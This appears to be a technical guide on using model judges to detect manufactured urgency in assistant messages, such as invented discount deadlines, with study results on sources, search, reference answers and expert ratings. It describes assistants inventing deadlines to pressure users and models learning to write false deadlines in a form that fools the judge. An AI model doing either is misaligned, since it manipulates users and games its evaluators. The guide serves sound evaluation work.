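These results suggest two risks for a judge of urgency. If the judge flags most of the real visa deadlines in the training data, perhaps because they sound threatening, the model might stop mentioning visa deadlines, including ones it could state correctly. If the judge passes invented renewal deadlines that include an exact time and two prices, the model probably won't repeat a particular false date to other customers, but it might learn to write deadlines in that form.

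The experiments don't prove that either would happen. They covered short factual answers from small models, and the reward for "I don't know" gave the models an easy alternative. Yue and Vance didn't test whether the effect occurs in open-ended text. Their one task about refusing requests was inconclusive because the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories. An assistant that can leave out a deadline without penalty has an easy alternative like "I don't know", so the first risk is worth testing for.

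Yue and Vance recommend running the judge before training on answers the model gives with high confidence and counting rejections by kind of question. For urgency, the developer could take 50 deadlines known to be real in each of four areas, such as tax, visas, subscriptions and gas safety. If the judge rejected 40 of the 50 visa deadlines and 4 of 50 in each other area, the overall rejection rate would be only 26%, although the rate for visas was 80%. After training, the developer should check the same areas for deadlines the model no longer mentions.

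The researchers also tried training without a judge. They rewarded each model for giving the answer that at least 20 of 32 samples from its untrained version agreed on, or for saying "I don't know" if there was none. Overall, this worked about as well as training with an answer key, and the models declined to name only about a tenth of the former-state capitals they had known. Using this method to train models on urgency would be risky, because agreement among samples shows only that the model is consistent. An assistant that writes "tonight" in 28 of 32 renewal messages out of habit would earn a reward for inventing the deadline.

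### A test for the two causes

A developer can find out which remedy works by testing a different judge and, separately, giving the original judge the missing fact. The tests need cases where the truth is known, including deadlines the judge could have learned in training and ones it couldn't. The false claims should come from the evaluated model, because claims written by the developer may not contain the mistakes that model shares with the judge. The tests also need true claims with similar wording.

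The developer first runs a judge from the evaluated model's provider without giving it the fact. The second run uses a judge from another provider with the same instructions, still without the fact. The third run uses the first judge again and supplies the fact. Suppose the results for 100 false and 100 true claims of each kind are as follows.

| Deadline | Judge | False claims passed | True claims passed | Difference |
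|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Same provider | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Tax | Other provider | 25 | 90 | 65 |
| Tax | Same provider, with the official date | 5 | 97 | 92 |
| Renewal | Same provider | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Renewal | Other provider | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Renewal | Same provider, with the pricing record | 5 | 96 | 91 |

For tax deadlines, the new judge passes 35 fewer false claims than the first judge and just as many true ones, so the first judge probably shared some of the assistant's false beliefs that the new judge doesn't have. Supplying the official date removes 55 of the 60 errors, so it is the better remedy if the developer can get the date for every case.

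For renewals, the new judge passes 30 fewer false claims than the first judge, but also 30 fewer true ones. It is stricter, but no better at telling real deadlines from invented ones. The judges treat true and false claims differently only when they have the pricing record. A developer who tested only false claims would wrongly conclude that changing providers had fixed nearly half the problem.

If changing the provider has no effect, the judges may all lack the fact, or they may all hold the same false belief. To find out which, the developer can ask each judge when the tax return is due, without showing it the assistant's answer. A judge that keeps giving last year's date has a false belief, while one that answers "I don't know" or gives a different date each time lacks the fact. A judge that gives the right date but still passes the false warning has some other problem, such as leniency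 towards confident prose.

One replacement judge may not be enough, because errors can correlate strongly across providers. Trying two or three, including a weaker model, gives a better idea of how much changing the judge can help. The developer should also count "undetermined" verdicts separately. A new judge that returned "undetermined" for all 200 renewal claims would pass no false ones, but it would only have detected that a fact was missing and still couldn't tell which claims were true.

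With 100 claims in each group, only large effects will be clear. In the tax example, the difference between true and false claims passed rises by 35 points, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 50 if the developer treats the results as independent.

Even with the pricing record, the first judge passes five invented renewal deadlines. These errors aren't caused by missing information, because the record gives the end date. The judge may have overlooked that date or relied on the assistant's claim instead. A judge from another provider could catch these errors, so the developer should repeat the change of provider with the record attached.

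## Giving the judge source documents, records and search

A developer who has the pricing record can attach it to the judge's prompt. Without the record, the developer can give the judge a search engine, which may find a tax deadline but probably not the end date of one customer's discount. Both usually help, but a judge can do worse with a wrong or incomplete document than with none.

### What a source adds

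Kumar and colleagues gave a judge each item twice with the same prompt, once with the source document and once without it. One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had labelled by whether a document supports them. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

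Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the three judges' scores without the document differed by at most 0.022. None of the claims they checked were about urgency, but checking whether a document supports a claim is similar to checking whether a pricing record supports a deadline.

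A second test used RAGTruth, the annotated collection with the question about the cost of a second floor. Judges saw each answer with or without its retrieved passages. Their score was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The strongest judge scored 0.217 without the passages, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with them.

Much of the benefit came from judges flagging fewer correct statements. On a set of news summaries, a judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article and 31% with it. With the article, it also found slightly fewer of the errors. If an urgency judge tends to flag urgency by default, a pricing record might likewise help mostly by keeping it from flagging real deadlines.

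How much a source helps also depends on where the evidence of an error is. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by whether a reader could spot them from the answer alone. When all the evidence was outside the answer, the source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average. When all the evidence was in the answer, the source lowered the share found by 10 points. The pattern is weaker when two sets of translations are excluded, but it suggests giving the judge the record for renewal messages and leaving out extra documents when the conversation already settles the question.

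The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions only in a private repository. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their target and 50 went in the expected direction. No person checked the scoring, which matters most where a second model decided whether a judge's complaint matched a marked error. By that model's count, a judge found 91% of the errors in 400 answers with the source and 65% without it. A stricter rule based on matching quotations gave 92% with the source and 95% without it, so the advantage disappeared. The balanced accuracy figures for LLM-AggreFact and the F1 scores don't depend on the second model, so they are the better evidence.

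### Attaching the right part of the source

A company's price schedule may have hundreds of lines, only a few of which concern the customer. Kumar and colleagues tested how much of a source a judge needs by giving it only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% with the full source. But it missed the researchers' target because it made more false complaints, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36.

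An excerpt could mislead an urgency judge if it included a discount's end date but left out a later line extending the offer for existing customers. The developer should therefore choose excerpts by whether they apply to the customer as well as by similar wording.

Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and barely changed the share of errors found. Asking the judge to restate the source before grading lowered balanced accuracy on one set of summaries from 0.700 to 0.665. Mixing the right source in with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

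Giving the judge the wrong source led to far more false complaints than giving it none. The judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the right passages, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with passages from another question. It did find more errors with the wrong passages than with none, but probably because it flagged more text overall.

A price schedule for the wrong country or subscription plan would look as plausible to a judge as the right one. Before attaching a schedule, the developer's software should check that it matches the customer's account, plan and country, and attach nothing if none matches. Even a correct reference answer can mislead a judge, as it did on news summaries, though it helped on questions with only one right answer.

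### Revising answers on the judge's advice

Some systems send the judge's complaints back to the evaluated model and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit. The judge reported problems, the model revised its response, and the program counted how many requirements the new version met.

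| What the model received | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original responses) | 84% |
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

When the models revised responses to address the uninformed judge's complaints, they fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the responses had already met. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the models broke the remaining 146 while making other changes. When the researchers repeated the process for three rounds on 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

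The uninformed judge in this test had less information than most transcript-only judges, because it saw neither the user's request nor the requirements. In an exploratory follow-up, the judge saw the request with the requirements removed, as if the operator had put them in a system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

The results were less clear on factual questions. When a model revised its answers using complaints from a judge that had the question but not the source, accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Accuracy also fell to 74% when the model was simply told to revise, so the complaints may have done little extra harm. Giving the judge the facts did not guarantee an improvement either. On arithmetic problems, acting on complaints from an informed Gemini 2.5 Flash judge lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%, while acting on those from an informed Claude Haiku 4.5 judge raised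 it by about 6 points.

If a judge without the pricing record flagged all 100 renewal messages, an assistant that acted on those flags might delete the 30 real deadlines along with the 70 invented ones. When the developer can't supply the record, a person should review the flags before the assistant acts on them.

### Facts about the user

Whether urgency is warranted can also depend on the user's circumstances. Many adults with a fever can wait a day before seeing a doctor, but for someone having chemotherapy a fever can be an emergency. A judge whose input mentions the fever but not the chemotherapy could wrongly grade "Go to hospital now" as manufactured urgency.

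*Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2025), an exploratory study, found that evaluators who didn't know a user's circumstances rated the same finance and health advice as safer than evaluators who did. The study didn't test urgency, but a judge could make a similar mistake with pressure to act. "Move your savings today" may seem harmless until the judge learns that the user needs the money for next month's rent.

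If the assistant had a user profile or a memory of earlier conversations, the developer should give the judge the same information. If the user never mentioned the chemotherapy, the judge can instead assess whether the assistant should have asked about other conditions before deciding how urgent the fever was.

### Letting the judge search

For facts that someone has published, the judge can do the looking up itself. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested a judge that searches only when it is uncertain. It grades an answer as follows:

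1. The judge reads the question and the answer, and returns "True" or "False" from memory.
2. The system calculates the judge's uncertainty and accepts the verdict if this is below a threshold.
3. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the original question and gives the judge the titles, addresses and short extracts of the top three results.
4. The judge grades the answer again. The system accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold, and otherwise leaves the case for a person.

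If $p$ is the probability the judge gives to "True", its uncertainty is

$$U = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is highest, at 0.69, when the judge gives both verdicts the same probability. It is 0.67 when $p = 0.6$ and 0.33 when $p = 0.9$.

The researchers set both thresholds using questions with known answers. They chose the pair that accepted the most verdicts while keeping the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate below a chosen limit. With 12 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, that bound is about 19%, which meets a limit of 20%. With 15 errors, it is about 22%, so the thresholds must be stricter.

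The next table gives results for one small model, Qwen3-8B, grading its own answers to four sets of factual questions. The last two columns give the share of verdicts the system accepted with a 20% limit on errors.

| Questions | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search | Accepted from memory | Accepted with search available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% |
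| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% |

On PopQA, the judge did worse than chance from memory, perhaps because it accepted its own false answers as correct. Search doubled its accuracy. Search may also help with published tax deadlines, where the judge and the assistant might otherwise both rely on last year's date.

When Badshah and colleagues used the search prompt but left the space for results empty, the share of verdicts accepted on HotpotQA still rose from 5% to 57%. Real results raised it to 74%, so they accounted for only part of the increase. Developers testing search should include the same comparison, because otherwise they could mistake the effect of a changed prompt for the benefit of evidence.

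The guarantee on errors is also limited because it strictly holds only for thresholds fixed in advance, and the researchers picked theirs after trying many pairs on the same data. A version that corrects for this accepted only 30% of verdicts on HotpotQA and 5% on Natural Questions. The correction is deliberately severe, and the uncorrected thresholds did keep errors below the limit in the tests. A developer would still have to set new thresholds using deadlines known to be real or false, and repeat this after changing the judge or the assistant.

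Searching only when the judge is uncertain saves money but can miss mistakes the judge is confident about. In one example, a judge called it a "well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, then changed its verdict when the search results listed Johnny Depp instead. If a judge is just as sure that last year's tax deadline still applies, the system may accept its verdict without searching. Looking up every legal or tax deadline would be safer, however confident the judge is.

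Search increased the judge's uncertainty for 14% to 29% of the answers, most often on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Some searches missed the subject, others found only part of the evidence, and sometimes the judge had the right evidence but still reached the wrong verdict.

The system would need two changes to judge urgency. It searches for the user's question, but "How do I file my tax return?" may not bring up the date that the assistant's warning depends on. The developer should build the search from the assistant's claim, including the country and tax year. The search prompt also has the judge use its "best judgment" when results are inconclusive, but an urgency judge should return "undetermined" instead.

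SAGE, an earlier system by the same researchers, lets the judge search several times and use what it has found to decide what to look for next. For a visa deadline, the judge might first identify the type of visa and then look up the rule for that type. Badshah and colleagues say this approach improves accuracy, but that such systems often search when they don't need to and give no guarantee on the error rate.

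### When tools don't help

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges a choice of tools for deciding which of two answers was better. A model first decides which tools suit the answers. The fact-checking tool splits each answer into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense by itself, and searches the web for support. Another model then reads the results and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system returns an ordinary judge's verdict.

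Splitting an answer into claims suits the renewal message, because the tool would check the end date and the new price separately. But the tool would need access to the pricing record instead of the web.

The tools raised the accuracy of GPT-4o with a simple prompt from 63% to 81% on pairs of long factual answers, where the researchers had added errors to one answer in each pair. With a more detailed prompt that told the judge to write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without tools and 80% with them. A developer should therefore try a better prompt before adding search, at least for facts the judge might have learned in training.

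Findeis and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts on general questions and found that the system had chosen the wrong tool in 9. For example, it sometimes checked facts when it should have preferred the answer that refused an unsafe request. An urgency judge could similarly confirm a date but ignore an appeal to guilt in the same message.

Some claims of urgency depend on a calculation, which a judge could check by running code. Suppose an assistant tells a user who owes £200 at 30% annual interest, "Pay today, because the interest will double your debt within a week." A week's interest is about £1.15, so the urgency is manufactured. But being able to run code doesn't make a judge reliable at arithmetic. On one set of difficult word problems, a judge with a detailed prompt and no tools did better than every version with tools, though judges with tools did better on another set.

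### When the record leaves something out

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how judges handle gaps in authoritative records, using technical standards published by the Internet Engineering Task Force. The publisher's index lists which standards have replaced earlier ones. The judges had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that was still in force on a given date.

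Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judges had to infer it. When the judges were also given a correct line from the index, each of the four caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. A simple program that looked up the index would have caught all 48.

The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". The next table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

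| Judge | Texts only | Texts and record, "in force" | Record worded "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer outdated citations after they saw the record. The same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true, but it helped the judges catch few of the citations they had started to miss.

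Warning the judges about gaps restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma, although Claude's recovery wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The warning also brought back false alarms. Of 48 answers citing standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 from the texts alone, none with the record, and 8 again with the warning. Shah and colleagues think the warning made judges go back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record.

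The judges rarely mentioned a conflict between the two. When the researchers gave them a specific way to report one, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 citations, while the other three judges used it for at most 3. It therefore makes sense to ask a judge to report conflicting evidence, but the developer can't assume that the judge will do so.

The closest parallel in urgency grading is an extended offer. Suppose the price schedule still shows a discount ending tonight, but the marketing team has extended it to Sunday by email. A judge given both documents might pass "The discounted price ends tonight" because it matches the schedule, even if the judge would have noticed the extension when given only the email.

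One solution is to keep the two checks separate. A program looks up the date in the schedule, the judge reads the other documents without seeing the schedule, and a person resolves any disagreement. Shah and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but their results suggest how much human review it would require. With Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the texts, a person would have reviewed 23 of the 24 citations affected by gaps, along with 6 of the 48 updated standards, which needed no correction.

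Their evidence comes from one collection of documents, and most replacements had nearly the same title as the standard they replaced. The judges caught fewer replacements when the titles differed. An email extending a discount may look nothing like a price schedule, so a judge could miss the email even without a misleading record.

### What silence in the pricing record means

In the email example, the schedule contained an out-of-date entry. A pricing record can also omit a real deadline, and a judge that relies on that record will then flag a warning the customer needed.

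In the earlier example of 100 renewal messages, 30 state a real deadline and 70 state an invented one. Suppose the record lists 60% of the real deadlines, or 18, and contains no false entries. A judge that treats every unlisted deadline as invented is right about 18 + 70 = 88 messages. That is more than the 70 that a transcript-only judge can get right on average, but the judge wrongly flags the other 12 real deadlines as invented.

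If $p$ is the share of stated deadlines that are real and $c$ is the share of real ones the record lists, the probability that an unlisted deadline is real is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{unlisted}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

In the example this is 0.12/0.82, or 15%. The result changes a lot if most of the assistant's deadlines are real, as the next table shows for 100 messages.

| Real deadlines | Share of them the record lists | Correct verdicts | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
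|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 88 | 12 | 15% |
| 30 | 90% | 97 | 3 | 4% |
| 90 | 60% | 64 | 36 | 78% |
| 90 | 90% | 91 | 9 | 47% |

A judge using the same incomplete record is right 88% of the time when it grades an assistant that usually invents deadlines, and 64% of the time when it grades one that usually doesn't. A judge that passed every message from the second assistant would be right 90% of the time.

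The judge could instead return "undetermined" whenever the record has no entry. In the original example, it would then decide only the 18 listed cases, all correctly, and the other 82 would need a person or another source. For a report on discount messages, a developer might prefer the 88 correct verdicts. If the verdicts will become training penalties, the 12 false flags matter more, especially if they all fall on one kind of offer, such as new offers that staff haven't entered yet.

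A developer can still estimate how many deadlines are real without determining whether each one is. The deadlines in 18 of the 100 messages appear in the record, which lists 60% of real deadlines, so about 18/0.6 = 30 are real. To measure how complete the record is, the developer could find customers whose price rose when an offer ended, perhaps from their bills, and count how many of those end dates are in the record.

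### Working rules

- Fetch every fact the urgency depends on. For the renewal message, these are the end date, the new price and whether both apply to this customer. The judge should cite the line of the record that supports its verdict on each one.
- Use the date of the message, not the date of grading. If the assistant wrote "ends tonight" on 14 June and the company extended the offer on 15 June, the judge should assess the assistant's grounds from the record as it stood on 14 June. To report whether the deadline turned out to be real, the developer also needs the later record.
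- Test whether the judge compares dates at all. In a pilot by Shah and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but also flagged 43 of 48 that had been correct on the date in question. Two worked examples in the prompt cut those false alarms to 5.
- Save the search results. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches three months later, many of the top pages had changed. Their error rates stayed below the limit, but they were asking trivia questions, and a page about a deadline is more likely to change its answer.
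- Delete some entries from a complete record and grade the affected cases again, with and without the record. If the judge then makes the same mistakes as a simple lookup, it is adding nothing to the record on those cases.
- Return "undetermined" when no source covers this customer on this date, when sources conflict and nobody has decided which takes precedence, or when the record is silent and the developer doesn't know how complete it is.

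A judge can't use search to learn the outcome of a decision that nobody has made yet, such as whether the company will double its price next month. It also can't find an extension that a manager agreed to by phone and never wrote down.

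## Giving the judge a reference answer or an expert's urgency rating

A manager who agreed by phone to extend an offer can still tell the person preparing the test cases about it. That person can then add the correct answer to the judge's prompt as a reference answer, for example "This customer's discount ends at 23:59 on 14 June, and the monthly fee then rises from £12 to £24." The judge then only has to decide whether the assistant's message agrees with the reference, rather than find out when the discount ends.

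### Comparing two texts instead of finding the truth

Comparing two texts is easier than establishing a fact, but the verdict now depends on whoever wrote the reference. Suppose the judge must say whether each deadline is real. The references are right about this in a share $a$ of cases, and the judge compares the message with the reference correctly in a share $c$. If the two kinds of error are independent, the verdict is right when both steps succeed, or when both fail and the errors cancel out:

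$$P(\text{correct}) = ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

If 90% of the references and 98% of the judge's comparisons are right, the judge's accuracy is 88.4%. A judge that compared perfectly would reach only 90%, because it would repeat every error in the references. Raising the accuracy of the references to 98% and keeping the original judge gives 96.1%, so in this example the developer gains more from checking the references than from using a better judge.

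A simple program can't always do the comparison, because models phrase the same answer in many ways. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted how often a fixed text pattern failed to extract a model's answer on multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the pattern failed on 97.6% of answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model and on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. Renewal messages vary more than multiple-choice answers, since "ends tonight", "you have until midnight" and "14 June is your last day" can all state the same deadline.

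The judge also needs rules for partial matches. In a 2024 paper also called *Judging the Judges*, human annotators were told to mark "December" wrong when the reference was "December 20", and to accept extra details unless they were incorrect or contradicted the rest of the answer. These rules make sense for a quiz, but an assistant that says the discount "ends in June" has left out a useful detail without inventing any pressure. A judge that marks this answer wrong for vagueness shouldn't report it as manufactured urgency.

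### When the judge writes its own reference

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described an early form of this method, called *reference-guided grading*, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 grade two small models' answers to ten math questions, and showed it each pair in both orders. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

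| GPT-4's prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 14 of 20 |
| Reason step by step before grading | 6 of 20 |
| Compare with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

The fall from 14 failures to 3 is large, but with only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance.

GPT-4 wrote these reference answers itself, without seeing the answers it had to grade, so they contained no information from outside the model. They helped because GPT-4 could solve some of the problems on its own but was misled by wrong answers when grading them.

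A judge of tax warnings could benefit in the same way. If the developer asks the judge for the filing deadline before showing it the assistant's warning, a confident false date can't influence its answer. The method fails for the renewal message because the judge would have to guess the end date and then grade the assistant against that guess.

Model judges still have difficulty grading a whole line of mathematical reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared judges' marks for real students' work with experts' marks. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was off by two points or more on 26.3% of the answers, and GPT-5.2 on 41.1%. Where judges and experts disagreed most, the judges' most common fault was misjudging how serious an error was. They often gave partial credit for a wrong calculation where the experts followed the marking scheme strictly. A judge of urgency might likewise be too lenient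 with a message that has the right end date but an invented price, so the reference should specify that a false price alone fails the message.

### Questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a judge's ability to grade answers to a question is closely connected to its ability to answer that question. High overall agreement with human annotators can hide poor grading on the questions the judge can't answer. Suppose a judge knows the answer to 80 of 100 questions and agrees with the annotators on 95% of those, but on only 60% of the other 20. Its overall agreement is still 88%.

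For urgency, a developer should therefore report agreement on private end dates separately from agreement on cases like the parking fine.

Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person. With better references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human annotators more often than GPT-4o did with model-written references.

Judges still make mistakes when the reference answer is correct. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 mathematics verdicts from each of three judges that had the correct answer. Gemma 2 27B was too permissive, with a false positive rate of 15% and no false negatives. GPT-4o was too harsh, with a false negative rate of 10% and no false positives. All of these errors involved units. All three judges are older models, but the reference should still include the units. The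 same weakness would be easy to miss in a renewal message, where "£24" could be a monthly or a yearly fee and "midnight" depends on the time zone.

### When a correct reference does harm

A reference is most useful when it contains the only acceptable answer. Kumar and colleagues tested references that don't, using news articles with human-written reference summaries. A judge had to find the factual errors in other summaries of the same articles. The tests also showed how much a source document helps. The results for the four versions of the task were as follows.

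| Material shown with the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Precision of flags | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the reference was no better than giving it neither the reference nor the article. The article alone raised precision by 0.195, from 0.544 to 0.739, but adding the reference lowered it by 0.160, which is 82% of that gain.

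The references were accurate, but each was only one of many good summaries. An article about a flood might mention the number of people evacuated and the cost of repairs. If the reference summary mentions only the evacuation, a judge that relies on it may flag a true sentence about repairs as an error. The judge found more of the real errors when it had the reference as well as the article (93% compared with 84%), but it did so by flagging far more text.

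Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries takes less work than finding the relevant passage in an article. They didn't test this explanation. Two repeat runs gave similar results, but every run used the same judge and the same collection of articles.

The reference had the opposite effect on questions with a single correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a source nor a reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Giving it both raised accuracy by about 0.05 over the source alone. Part of the reference's advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to pass. On false answers, where the judge can't rely on repetition, it caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the source.

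A judge given no reference answer may still supply its own. On the same questions, a judge without the source flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and grade against that, but the prompts also differed in wording, so this isn't certain. If they're right, a judge that reads "When is my tax return due?" may compare the assistant's warning with last year's deadline.

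### Urgency advice has many acceptable wordings

One message can contain both kinds of task. "The discount ends on 14 June" has one correct date, so a reference answer should help the judge check it. Advice is more like a summary, because several quite different responses can be right.

When a patient develops a fever during chemotherapy, "Go to hospital now" and "Call your cancer ward's emergency line immediately" may both be good advice. A judge might mark the phone call as too weak if its reference answer contains only the advice to go to hospital, or flag the hospital trip as manufactured urgency if the reference contains only the phone call. No published experiment appears to have tested this, but the result for news summaries gives a reason to expect it.

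A developer who can list every acceptable answer can give the judge the whole list. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) did this for questions with several correct answers, and the judge's verdicts matched a human annotator's 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for questions with a single answer. These were factual questions, though, and no list could cover every reasonable way to tell a patient to get help. For advice, the developer can instead describe the range of acceptable actions and how soon the user should take them.

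### Judges that are stricter than the official answer requires

A short reference answer can make a judge too strict, as a study of legal questions shows. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had asked South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules, along with the agency's replies. GPT-4o judged models' answers by comparing them with those replies. To check the judge, two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's own answers to the questions, using the agency's replies and the relevant laws.

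| | Correct according to the researchers | Incorrect according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the judge | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Failed by the judge | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The researchers rated 72% of the answers correct, while the judge passed 62%. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all the answers, or 15% of the correct ones, and wrongly passed 0.9%, or about 3% of the incorrect ones. The judge, GPT-4o, was grading its own answers, so favouritism towards itself can't explain the low pass rate.

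Most of the wrongly failed answers were graded against a brief official reply. The judge treated the reply as complete and marked down answers that gave more specific details. If a developer's reference says only "The discount ends on 14 June," a judge could similarly fail an assistant that adds the new price, even though the pricing record confirms it. In training, this would teach the assistant to leave out the fact that explains why the deadline matters. The reference should list the supporting facts as well as the date, and the judge should send any other claims to be checked separately against the record.

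Finer grades make disagreement more likely. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had judges sort 330 answers into "correct", "incomplete" and "incorrect", using prepared reference answers. Human and model labels agreed on 82% to 84% of answers when "correct" and "incomplete" were counted as the same label, but on only 50% to 69% when the two were counted separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the same information when those labels were merged, but its agreement with human labels was 14 percentage points higher than the Llama model's when all three were used. A developer who only needs to know whether urgency was manufactured is better off asking for a yes-or-no answer than a ten-point urgency score.

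A reference can also depend on a document that the judge doesn't have. Korean fire-safety laws often leave a definition to another law, and Chae and colleagues tested what five models did when they saw only the first of two linked documents. Each multiple-choice question included an option saying that the information was insufficient. That option was always correct, but the models chose it in 43% to 72% of cases. The models weren't grading, but a judge could make the same mistake with a reference that reads "The discount ends on the date in the customer's contract." If the judge can't see the contract, its verdict on any date the graded model gives should be "undetermined".

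### What a doctor's urgency rating measures

Doctors and nurses routinely decide which patients need help first, so medicine is a natural place to look for expert references. Medical researchers already use model judges widely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Comparisons of the judges with human experts often found moderate to strong agreement, though it varied considerably between tasks.

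Before relying on a figure for how well a judge agrees with experts about urgency, a developer needs to know what the experts rated. They could rate how urgently the patient needs care, or how strongly the chatbot told the patient to seek it. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a harmless muscle twitch to go to the emergency department at once. On a scale from "no referral" to "urgent referral", a doctor and a judge would both give the answer the top rating. Their agreement would show that the judge can recognise an urgent referral, but not that it can tell whether the patient needed one.

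To use doctors' ratings as the reference for warranted urgency, the developer should have the doctors rate how urgently the patient needs care before they see the chatbot's answer. A separate rating can then describe how much urgency the answer conveys. If the answer conveys much more urgency than the doctors thought was warranted, that is evidence that the chatbot manufactured it. If the answer conveys much less, that suggests the chatbot understated a danger.

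The measure of agreement matters too. Li and colleagues list Cohen's kappa among the usual measures for categories and ordered scales. Its weighted form counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases that one rater puts at level $i$ and the other at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

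Suppose a doctor rates 100 patients on a three-level scale and finds that 60 can wait, 30 should see a doctor within a day and 10 need care immediately. Two judges then rate the same patients, and each makes ten mistakes.

| | Mistakes | Emergencies recognised | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Rates all 10 emergencies as "within a day" | 0 of 10 | 0.86 |
| Judge B | Rates 10 patients who can wait as "within a day" | 10 of 10 | 0.89 |

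Judge A misses every emergency, so it would flag ten warranted calls for immediate care as manufactured urgency. Judge B's mistakes would at worst leave ten unnecessary appointments unflagged. Both judges would look excellent in a report that gave only kappa, so a developer should report errors on emergencies separately, along with the direction of each error.

### Keeping the experts' disagreements

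Doctors can disagree about how long a patient can safely wait, and the specialists who labelled manipulative cues may have disagreed about what counts as manipulation. A single rating doesn't show such disagreement. According to *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), most existing datasets of human judgements contain only one annotation per item, because collecting more is expensive.

Suppose 60% of doctors would send the patient to hospital immediately in each of a set of difficult cases, and 40% would wait until morning. If the reference for each case comes from one doctor chosen at random, a judge that always gives the majority view will match it only 60% of the time. A developer could mistake this for poor judgement and keep adjusting the prompt, although no judge could reliably do better without knowing which doctor supplied each rating.

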